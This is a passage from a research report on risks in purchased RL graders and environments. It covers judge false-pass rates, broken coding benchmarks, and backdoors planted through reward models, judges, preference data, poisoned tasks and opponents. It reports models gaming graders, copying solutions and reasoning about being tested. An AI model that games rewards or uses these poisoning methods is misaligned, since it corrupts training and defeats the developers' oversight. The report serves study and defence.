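| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge (specialised) | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier (specialised) | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (specialised) | 1.1% | 11.5% |

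The worst case is the highest rate for any one input on any one collection. An average can hide a high rate on a single input. General-Verifier rejected most of the inputs nearly every time, but it passed "Thought process:" on 87 percent of the competition maths questions.

The judge that ruined the run would have passed ordinary quality checks. On real answers to 500 questions, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). Yet it marked the word "Solution" alone as correct on 90.9 percent of the competition questions, which is the problem from the 2 percent example occurring in a real model.

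The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was much harder to fool than the one ten times its size, so using a larger judge gave no protection. Having the judge reason before answering and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help either. The average rate at which the large Qwen judge was fooled fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent, but the small judge's rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions, so that it compared only the attempt and the reference answer, worked far better on maths. The large judge's average rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6 percent to zero. Results were mixed on the two collections of general questions, where the average fell from 51.4 to 4.9 percent on one but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on the other. A judge also often needs to see the question to grade answers of this kind.

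Zhao and colleagues also trained two judges to be more resistant. They added 20,000 opening sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written for other solutions, to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and marked all the additions NO. None of the ten test inputs was among them. After this training, the smaller judge had an average false-pass rate of 0.1 percent and the larger one 0.8 percent, and the smaller one's agreement with humans was 0.90. The repair took little work and carried over to inputs the judges hadn't seen. But the researchers tested the repaired judges only on fixed inputs, not against a model that kept searching for new ones during training.

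Later work has confirmed the weakness and clarified its extent. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for tokens a judge would accept and found false-pass rates above 90 percent on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, though they call this an upper bound. When more realistic tokens were appended to an answer, the rates reached 27.5 to 58 percent on judges based on Llama and at most 23 percent on those based on Qwen or Gemma. Collapse occurred in only 5 of 10 repeated runs on maths problems, mostly because the model learned to submit nothing.

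That study also repaired its judges, and this time tested them inside RL. The repair prevented all eight of the collapses that false passes had caused across two question sets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new tokens that got past the repaired judges between 9 and 31 percent of the time. A supplier that advertises a hardened judge may be right about every known attack, but the buyer still doesn't know what new ones its own model will find during weeks of training.

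A separate study in the same review found that judges that write out a verdict were fooled by simple patterns in up to 78 percent of cases, while classifiers trained to output only a score resisted them. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better on these ten inputs, which anyone can now include in a test.

### Tests that check the wrong thing

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) attributes this to rigid matching rules, which reject valid answers because of how the model wrote them. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5 percent were correct. Settings also make a large difference. Four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of the same set of correct answers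 written in alternative forms. One also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more. A developer could get any of these errors from a respected checker on its default settings.

Unit tests can pass wrong code or fail correct code. The best recent evidence of how often this happens comes from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks taken from the change histories of software repositories. A model must change the code and then pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026. In July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

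In the audit, an automatic filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could access the code and run the tests then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

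OpenAI sorts the flaws into four types. Overly strict tests require details that the prompt never mentions, underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. These three types mainly produce false fails. The fourth, low-coverage tests, check too little of the requested feature and produce false passes. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents chose it for 4.1 percent. The two groups therefore disagreed most about false passes, which do more damage in training than false fails.

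OpenAI audited a benchmark on which its own models compete, so it has an interest in explaining their failures. But it had also endorsed the benchmark five months earlier and had to publicly retract that endorsement. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which covers the whole set, gives a somewhat lower estimate. It puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent, partly because some tests require a class to have exactly the name the original programmer gave it.

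This evidence doesn't show how many bought training tasks are broken. Buyers pay for quality and may get better work than a free benchmark offers, or worse, because bought tasks lack the thousands of users who complain about a public benchmark. Many bought coding tasks also come from repository histories, and OpenAI blames that method for much of the trouble because engineers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, not to recognise every valid solution. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to reward hacking.

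An unsolvable training task wastes money if every attempt fails, because the model learns nothing. If there is a way to cheat, however, the only attempts that pass are cheats, and training reinforces them. When one attempt in 64 passes, the advantage formula gives it +7.9, the largest advantage possible at that group size. Models do find ways to cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solution from a project's history instead of solving the task.

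Low-coverage tests are also easy to beat on purpose. Gupta and Joshi cite an attacker program that, after several tries, got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-bench Pro. Having a language model write additional tests doesn't easily solve the problem, since 61.9 percent of such tests in the same study were defective and rejected the reference solution.

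Models don't always learn to exploit these holes during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied naturally occurring weak test suites in three model families. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak suites raised the training score by 8.4 points but left accuracy on held-out tests practically unchanged, and that false passes didn't multiply over 800 steps. The theory predicts this when $J$ is positive. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, concentrated in tasks that a check before training could have identified. The tests covered short Python exercises. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on long tasks in which a model uses tools, where developers now spend much of their money, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used a Qwen model.

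### What a model may learn besides the cheat

Besides damaging the skill that the grader was meant to teach, reward hacking might change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of whether this happens to models that learn to cheat in its production training environments. If it does, a loophole in a few purchased coding tasks could make a model less honest in conversations that have nothing to do with code.

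Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI later applied two of the Anthropic study's tests to o3, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They examined a stretch of RL training that came before any safety training and found no misaligned behaviour or reasoning. This is weak counterevidence because the model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during that stretch. The result suggests that large-scale RL doesn't automatically produce this kind of misalignment, but it doesn't show what happens to a model that has learned to reward hack.

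They did find that the model's reasoning referred increasingly to rewards, hidden tests and monitoring over the course of training, including in tasks that mentioned none of these. In safety tests, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that somebody might be testing its alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this phase of training contained no alignment tasks. The model sometimes searched the environment for a grader that it assumed was there.

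Safety training afterwards had uneven effects. In a scenario about falsifying logs, reasoning about graders fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of attempts, and the misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. In an impossible coding task, the reasoning barely declined, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether a decline means that the model has stopped thinking about graders or has only stopped writing about them. This matters to anyone who buys training environments, because a model that has learned to consider how its work will be scored is more likely to find a flaw in the scoring, including one that earlier models never found.

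### Graders that saw the model's reasoning by mistake

The observations about o3 rely on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating or planning to deceive. If a grader scores this text too, training may teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behaviour. Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from graders, but in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had failed to do so.

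Anthropic's largest known lapse exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier error had affected far fewer episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk from the model as "very low, but higher than for previous models", a rating that covers far more than this error. The company's August 2026 risk report has a section on exposing the chain of thought to grading, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

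OpenAI investigated its own lapse and concluded that the accident probably hadn't made the affected models' reasoning much less informative. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, largely agrees. It estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80 percent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about deploying those models.

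These appear to have been the developers' own mistakes rather than a supplier's. Redwood describes Anthropic's as technical errors and faults the company's development process for letting them recur. But the same mistake could happen with a bought grader, because a setting in the training software determines which parts of an attempt the grader receives. If the software came from outside, the developer may not know the default setting. If another company hosts the grader, the mistake would also send the model's private reasoning to that company's servers.

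## Graders and environments that are tampered with

A faulty grader trains bad behaviour into a model by accident, whereas an attacker who tampers with a grader can choose the behaviour. The attacker can also choose when the behaviour appears, which makes it much harder to find. The usual design is a backdoor, in which the grader scores almost everything correctly and rewards what the attacker wants only when the input contains a trigger.

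### How a backdoor passes from the grader to the model

Suppose a company sells bug-fixing tasks, and somebody has tampered with its graders. On most tasks, the grader runs the tests and passes code that works. But when the prompt mentions a certain payment library, the grader passes only fixes that leave a particular security hole open. The training software rewards both kinds of passing code in the same way, so the model learns to write insecure code when the prompt mentions the library and working code when it doesn't.

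Under the GRPO advantage formula, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score. A grader can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, so this attack can't start unless at least one attempt happens to leave the hole open.

The trigger also has to appear in the training prompts, which a company that sells only a grader may have no control over. A supplier of complete tasks is therefore in a stronger position than a supplier of a reward model, because it writes both the prompts and the grader. The grader then has to score some triggered attempts higher than others, because the model would again learn nothing if they all got full marks.

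### Control of the whole grader

In *BadGPT*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented what they called the first backdoor attack on RL fine-tuning of language models. The two-page paper used small models and is now mostly of historical interest. The attacker supplies a reward model that the victim uses for training. The researchers built theirs by training DistilBERT, a small language model, on 50,000 film reviews, after poisoning 10 percent of the data with a nonsense word as the trigger. They then used it to train GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to classify reviews as positive or negative.

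When the prompt contained the nonsense word, the trained model gave the attacker's answer 98.37 percent of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.64 percent, compared with 93.76 percent after clean training, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point. A buyer who checked either model on ordinary reviews would have seen nothing odd. Shi and colleagues did not test any defences.

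The task made the attack easier because a model that must choose between "positive" and "negative" will give each answer often, so the grader always has something to reward. The attack also required the trigger to appear in the training prompts, and the threat model allowed for a victim who took both the reward model and the training algorithm from the attacker.

An attacker can also alter the scores directly instead of training a reward model to produce altered ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* to plant a backdoor in two simulated walking robots. Without the backdoor's trigger, performance fell by 2.18 percent in one robot and 4.59 percent in the other. With it, performance fell by up to 82.31 and 71.27 percent. The robots aren't language models, but a company that hosts a grader and returns a number for each attempt has the same access.

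Developers increasingly use judge models where they once used reward models, and judges can carry backdoors too. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B to score answers from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10 percent of its training data so that it would give top marks to answers containing a trigger. They compared three levels of access, testing a rare word as the trigger on 80 prompts.

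| What the attacker controls in the judge's training data | Average score, before and after | Share of top marks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the answers, but not their marks | 1.31 → 2.33 | 0% → 1.25% |
| Answers and marks, but not which ones the judge's maker uses | 1.35 → 2.96 | 0% → 25% |
| Everything | 1.51 → 4.90 | 0% → 93.8% |

The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's access. An outsider who could only post text on the web and hope someone collected it gained little with the rare word as a trigger and nothing with subtler triggers. A dishonest annotator did much better, especially when the trigger was a writing style, which raised the share of top marks from 13.8 to 85 percent. An attacker with full control got top marks 81.2 percent of the time by poisoning only 1 percent of the data. The attack also worked on judges built from Qwen1.5 7B and Llama 3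 8B, with success rates of 90 and 78.75 percent.

It is hard to tell from these experiments how much tampering harms a judge's normal performance. Tong and colleagues measured how often the judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers. Agreement started at only 42.5 percent and fell by 2.56 points on average. The change varied a lot between set-ups, and one judge lost 22.5 points, a drop that a buyer might notice.

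The best defence was to average the judge's weights with those of a second judge fine-tuned from the same base model. This cut the share of top marks from 93.8 percent to zero, even though both judges were poisoned, and raised agreement on clean answers to 53.8 percent. Further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the share of top marks to 6.25 percent, while showing the judge worked examples of good scoring reduced it only to 75 percent. Averaging takes little compute, but the developer needs the judge's weights and a suitable second model, so it can't help with a hosted judge.

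Tong and colleagues used their judges to evaluate finished models, not to train them, and these backdoors probably wouldn't pass into a trained model. In most of the experiments, the trigger is in the answer. A model that stumbled on it during RL would start to write it everywhere, much like the model that learned to answer "Thought Process:", and the developer would probably see it in the logs. When the researchers put the trigger in the instruction, the judge gave top marks 60 percent of the time. But it rewarded answers in general rather than a behaviour the attacker had chosen, so a model would have had little to learn from its scores. *BadJudge* shows that a judge can hide a rule from ordinary checks, but the researchers didn't test the more selective rule needed to train a backdoor into a model.

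In a side experiment, Tong and colleagues poisoned a safety classifier, based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, to label unsafe text as safe when a trigger was present. The trigger raised the classifier's error rate from 45 to 83 percent, while its accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 92.7 percent. If a developer used such a classifier to penalise harmful answers during training, the penalty would mostly disappear whenever the trigger was present.

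### Control of the preference data

Many developers train their own reward models and buy only the preference data. A dishonest contractor then can't change the reward model directly and may not be able to change the answers being compared, but can still label the worse answer as better.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested how many preference labels an attacker must flip to promote chosen answers. They trained a safety reward model based on LLaMA-7B on 30,000 pairs of answers. Flipping 0.3 percent of the labels, or about 90, gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100 percent, and several published defences against poisoning made almost no difference. The attack has no trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor. The researchers ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost. In their other experiments, which included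 simulated robots and product recommendations, the attacker often had to flip between 1 and 10 percent of the labels.

Wu and colleagues argue that manual screening can't reliably catch false preference labels, because preferences are subjective and a false label may look like an unusual opinion. That seems right for questions of taste but is less convincing for safety data. If a contractor prefers instructions for a crime over a refusal, a reviewer has good reason to question the label.

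A corrupted reward model must still pass its error on to the model in training, which is the difficult part. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the effects of poisoned data through the whole process in Llama 3 8B and in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older RL method than GRPO. The attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests that ended in a certain innocent-looking sentence. It had almost no effect when 5 percent of the preference pairs were poisoned and everything else was clean.

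The researchers also tried poisoning the supervised fine-tuning that comes before RL. About 90 altered examples made the model comply with over 90 percent of triggered requests, but clean preference training afterwards brought that rate close to zero. Poisoning either stage alone looked harmless in tests, but when they poisoned both with the same trigger, the backdoor worked in all but the smallest model.

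This is probably because a poisoned reward model can only reinforce harmful answers that the model in training produces, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests rarely produces them. The altered fine-tuning examples supply those answers, and the reward model then preserves the behaviour when clean training would have removed it. Buying example solutions and preference data from the same supplier is therefore riskier than buying them from separate suppliers. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers who used different triggers and didn't know about each other. When training used PPO, the trigger planted during fine-tuning had no measurable effect, and the other had hardly any.

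Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). This makes poisoning easier, because the model learns from the marked answers and doesn't have to produce the bad behaviour first. Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model had resisted the attack through PPO, but poisoning 1.5 percent of the DPO data alone gave the attack a success rate of 92.8 percent.

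*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) puts the necessary share even lower, at 0.5 percent, or about 212 of 42,537 pairs, compared with at least 4 percent for PPO in earlier work. The experiments used Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-4 rated how harmful the Llama model's answers to triggered prompts were on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the rating was 3.42 with 0.5 percent poisoned and 4.32 with 5 percent, so the smaller share worked only partly. Even this required choosing the most influential pairs, which the attacker identified by first training a model on the clean data. With randomly chosen pairs, the rating at 0.5 percent was only 2.26. The most influential pairs differed between models, and those for Llama hardly overlapped with the others, so a contractor who doesn't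 know which model the developer is training would probably need to poison more. However, a standard method for finding anomalies in training data failed to separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones even at 5 percent.

Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO because they consider it essentially immune to preference poisoning. They describe GRPO as scoring attempts with automatic rules, so that it uses no outside preference labels. Many current runs work this way, but GRPO can also use a learned reward model, as DeepSeek's original GRPO run did, and another developer could train such a model on purchased preference data. Even when the scores come from automatic rules, an attacker may still be able to poison the tasks.

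### Control of the tasks, with an honest grader

*Backdoors in RLVR* shows that a developer can still be vulnerable to backdoors if it writes its own grader and buys only prompts and reference answers. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program checks the final answer. In the attack, this program works as intended and the reference answers are correct.

Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request. Its instructions make a refusal end the response before the model has solved the problem. The checker gives a 1 to an attempt that complies and solves the problem, and a 0 to one that refuses, because it contains no solution to check. Both scores are correct, but over many attempts the model learns that refusing lowers its reward when these instructions appear.

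The researchers mixed 200 such prompts into training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science and programming tasks, about 2 percent of the total. The results for maths were as follows.

| Model | Harmful responses with the trigger, original model | Harmful responses with the trigger, after poisoned training | Maths score after clean training | Maths score after poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
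| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 62.1 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

The attack cost nothing measurable in maths, and safety on requests without the trigger stayed within a point of the cleanly trained models. Reward curves looked normal during training too. (The paper's summary speaks of an average 73 percent loss of safety, which is hard to match with these figures. Across all three subjects, the rate of harmful responses rose by 43 to 67 points.)

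The instructions explain only part of the result. When the trigger accompanied requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 31 percent of the time on the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 64.5 percent of the time after poisoned training. The behaviour also spread beyond maths to tests in which a model writes dangerous code or misuses tools.

Four defences reduced the attack's success rate in the 3-billion-parameter model only from 68.9 percent to between 56.5 and 61.5 percent. Two of them were designed for backdoors, and these worked much better on a backdoor that the researchers planted with supervised fine-tuning, cutting its success rate from 78.8 percent to 28.5 percent with one defence and 23.5 percent with the other. A backdoor learned through RL may therefore be harder to remove than one learned from examples, although this is a single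 comparison on a small model.

The method's main weakness is its trigger, a long block of instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this makes it easier to detect, and that the method works only for getting past a model's refusals. It couldn't plant the insecure payment code from the earlier example. Anyone who read one of the 200 prompts would also find a harmful request attached to a maths problem, which would look out of place in something sold as a maths exercise.

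### Control of an outside agent only

Some environments contain another agent, such as an opponent in a game. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives the attacker control of only this agent. The attacker can't see or change the scores, the tasks or the model in training. It can only watch the game and make legal moves, like any honest opponent.

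The opponent normally plays to win. Occasionally it makes a trigger sequence of moves and checks how the other player responds. If the response matches the behaviour the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. The environment correctly records that the player in training is doing well, so training reinforces whatever that player did just before. After a while the opponent goes back to playing normally. The attacker sets all of this up beforehand and changes nothing during the run.

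With triggers in 3 percent of the training data, the player being trained responded as the attacker wanted more than 90 percent of the time in the attacker's best case. An opponent who knew the trigger could then cut the player's total reward by over 80 percent. Liu and colleagues report that these results match those of earlier attacks that relied on far more access, and that the method extends to cooperative settings and to more than two players.

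The nearest equivalent in language-model training would be a simulated customer or negotiating partner that comes with a purchased environment. It could reward a model for a bad habit by being easy to please after a certain phrase. But Liu and colleagues studied agents that learn games, where there are few moves and the opponent can quickly tell what the other player did. A conversation allows far more responses, and the one the attacker wants to reward might never come up. It is also uncertain whether the robot-simulator attack described earlier would carry over to language models.

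### What carries over to frontier training

The models in these experiments are all small by current standards, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Whether bigger models are more vulnerable seems to depend on the attack. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, the attack's success rate fell slightly with size within the Qwen family, from 74.4 to 64.3 percent. Only the smallest model resisted Sanderson and colleagues' combined attack.

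The clearest increase in attack success with model size comes from an attack on pretraining data, with no grader involved. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1 percent of the text, so that the models would run an attacker's command when a file path contained a certain company's name. After clean fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts for 13.1 percent of triggered prompts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 51.9 percent in the 1.7-billion model and 92.7 percent in the 4-billion model. These results suggest that the problem won't go away by itself as models grow, though three small models are a thin basis for predictions about frontier models.

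Size might affect a tampered grader in another way. Frontier developers train their models thoroughly to refuse harmful requests, so the behaviour the attacker wants may be extremely rare. But these developers also generate many attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts will appear in about one in every 157 groups of 64 attempts. With enough triggered tasks, the grader will eventually score an attempt that shows the behaviour, and a lone success in a group gets the largest possible advantage.

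Later safety training can help, but the results conflict. Clean DPO almost erased the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted during fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0 percent before DPO and 91.3 percent after it, although both teams used preference data from the same Anthropic collection. The results probably differ because the backdoors do different things. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, and the safety data trains it to do the opposite. Hu and colleagues' backdoor involves shell commands that follow a file path, which the data doesn't cover. Safety training may well suppress a backdoor if it covers the attacker's chosen behaviour, but a sensible attacker would choose something it doesn't cover, such as a subtle flaw in code.

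Mixing suppliers protects against some poisoning attacks better than others. Dilution did little against the 200 poisoned maths prompts, but the poisoned share matters more for preference data. A supplier that provides a tenth of the preference pairs would have to falsify 40 percent of its own work to poison 4 percent of the whole set, which any reasonable quality check should reveal. It would have to falsify only 5 percent of its work to poison 0.5 percent of the set.

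Whether filtering works depends on what the poison looks like. A simple search would find the long instructions in the maths prompts but not a flipped preference mark, which contains no suspicious text. No text filter can find a rule hidden in a reward model's weights. Hu and colleagues wrote most of their successful poison as ordinary technical documents, with an ordinary file path as the trigger. An attacker who sells only a grader could likewise pick a trigger that the developer's own prompts already contain, and so wouldn't need to supply any prompts. But the bad behaviour would then appear in the training logs, where the developer might notice it.

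### How pressing is the threat?

Researchers planted every backdoor described here, and none of these experiments documents a tampered grader in a developer's real training run. That is weak reassurance, since a good backdoor has no noticeable effect until someone uses it, and a company that found one might not announce it. Research on the subject is also at an early stage. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) went through 863 works for *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* and selected only 45 for their review of security and judge models, and some of those use judges as a defence instead of studying attacks on them.

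Researchers disagree about which attacks are realistic. Liu and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that the attacker can read or rewrite the victim's observations and rewards. They argue that someone with that much access would hardly need a backdoor. They present their own attack as more realistic because the attacker only supplies an opponent, and note that people have downloaded pre-trained models from the public repository Hugging Face over 2.6 billion times. They also cite audits in which more than 40 percent of models from outside sources had exploitable vulnerabilities. But most vulnerabilities are mistakes, so that figure is weak evidence of how many people plant backdoors.

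Liu and colleagues' criticism is fair for a robotics lab that computes its own rewards, but not for a developer that buys graders. The owner of a hosted grader receives the attempts and sends back the scores, so it already has the access they consider unrealistic. A supplier of complete environments writes both the prompts and the scoring. The older, cruder attacks may therefore be more realistic in this market than the newer ones.

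There are several reasons to treat the threat as urgent. The attacks need little data, and the most successful ones leave ordinary test scores almost unchanged. Developers are also buying from many young companies, some of which have suppliers of their own, and an outsider who breaks into one supplier could reach several developers. The damage could be large because a backdoor in a widely used coding model would work wherever the attacker could place the trigger.

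A backdoor planted through a tampered grader or environment works only if the trigger appears during training, the model shows the behaviour at least occasionally, and no one notices. The attacker also needs a way to present the trigger to the finished model. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, about 50 poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning had as much effect as 200 poisoned RL tasks, and poisoning a reward model was the least effective of the three methods compared. A malicious supplier would therefore do better to corrupt its example solutions than its graders, unless it was worried about the developer later trying to remove the backdoor. A commercial supplier would also be risking its whole business, so the plausible attackers are mainly governments and people who have broken into a supplier's systems.

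For most developers, ordinary grader errors are the more urgent problem, because they are certain to occur and tampering may never happen. Simple precautions against tampering still seem worthwhile, particularly when one supplier provides both the prompts and the grader. A developer can run some of the purchased prompts through its own grader and compare the scores. This would expose a grader that rewards insecure code after a trigger, if the developer's grader checks for the flaw and the sample includes the trigger. It wouldn't expose the poisoned maths tasks, because a grader that hasn't been tampered with gives them the same scores.

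## Grader models controlled by another company

A hosted grader can distort a training run without any tampering or misconduct. Its owner decides which model answers the requests, when to replace that model, what customers may do with the scores, and who may be a customer. A developer that uses the grader depends on those decisions throughout the run. The owner is often also a competitor, because the companies with the strongest judge models sell their own models too.

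### Judges that favour their own kind

A judge model often scores its own text, or text from related models, higher than other text of the same quality. Researchers call this self-preference. This bias is easy to overestimate because a strong model's answers may deserve their high marks. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality.

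Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using tasks where a program can establish the truth. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, they turned each hidden test into a yes-or-no criterion and asked the judge whether a piece of code met it. They then looked only at tests that the code had really failed, and compared how often the judge wrongly passed its own code and other models' code:

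$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{false-pass rate on the judge's own output}}{\text{average false-pass rate on output from unrelated models}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The exercise was repeated on IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". These are seven of the twelve judges.

| Judge | Ratio on code | Accuracy on code | Ratio on instructions |
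|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 97% | 1.47 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.97 | 91% | 1.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.21 | 67% | 1.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 79% | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 77% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 65% | 1.30 |

GPT-5's ratio on code is high partly because it rarely passed unrelated models' failures. A false-pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the ratio implies that GPT-5 wrongly passed no more than about 5 percent of them. It was the most accurate judge in the study, but it was far worse at spotting failures in its own code than in unrelated models' code. Some of that gap may not be favouritism, because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may well misunderstand it again when it judges the code. On instructions, only two of the twelve judges had ratios statistically distinguishable from 1.

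In RL, the judge usually scores another model, so it matters whether the two are related. A bonus that the judge gives to every attempt at a task has no effect under GRPO, because the advantage formula subtracts the mean. Leniency towards wrong attempts doesn't cancel out. If a judge passes every right answer, but also passes 5 percent of an unrelated model's wrong answers and 30 percent of a relative's, then $J$, the gap between the average scores of right and wrong attempts, is 0.95 for the unrelated model and 0.70 for the relative. The smaller gap would usually slow training without reversing it. A judge that gives higher scores to attempts written in its own style could also teach that style. Pombal and colleagues measured scores, though, not how training on them affects a model.

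The bias varies a good deal in size and direction. On HealthBench, where doctors' criteria for medical chats leave more room for opinion, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points relative to a panel of judges, while Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percent, but a Qwen judge marked down a smaller Qwen model by 2.8 percent.

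*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that hiding the author's name removed only about 8 percent of the judges' self-preference, so they seem to respond to something in the text itself. Seven of the eight judges also kept their self-preference when the researchers removed the scoring rubric. A majority vote among judges from five model families works better. It reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' instruction tests but did not eliminate it.

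### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour an unrelated model that was trained on the output of a model related to the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They then used each set of answers to fine-tune one copy of Mistral 7B and one copy of Qwen2.5 14B. Pairs of these fine-tuned models answered the same test questions, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judged which answer was better.

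For students $i$ and $j$, let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that teacher $j$ gives student $i$, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of the two teachers' win rates for student $i$. The leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

If GPT-4o scores its student as winning 60 percent of the contests and Gemini scores the same student as winning 40 percent, the average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20 percent above the average for that student, the leakage score is 20 percent.

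For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent with Mistral students and 27.9 percent with Qwen students. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1 and 1.7 percent, so the effect nearly disappears for some pairs of judges. It is also weaker when the judge is less closely related to the model that generated the training data.

| Relation between judge and author of the data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
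| Author had itself learned from the judge's output | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The training method matters at least as much. The score dropped from 23.6 to 5.2 percent when the students learned through DPO from the teachers' verdicts on pairs of answers instead of from the teachers' own answers. A grader supplies only verdicts, so an outside grader alone should influence the student less than example solutions written by the same model.

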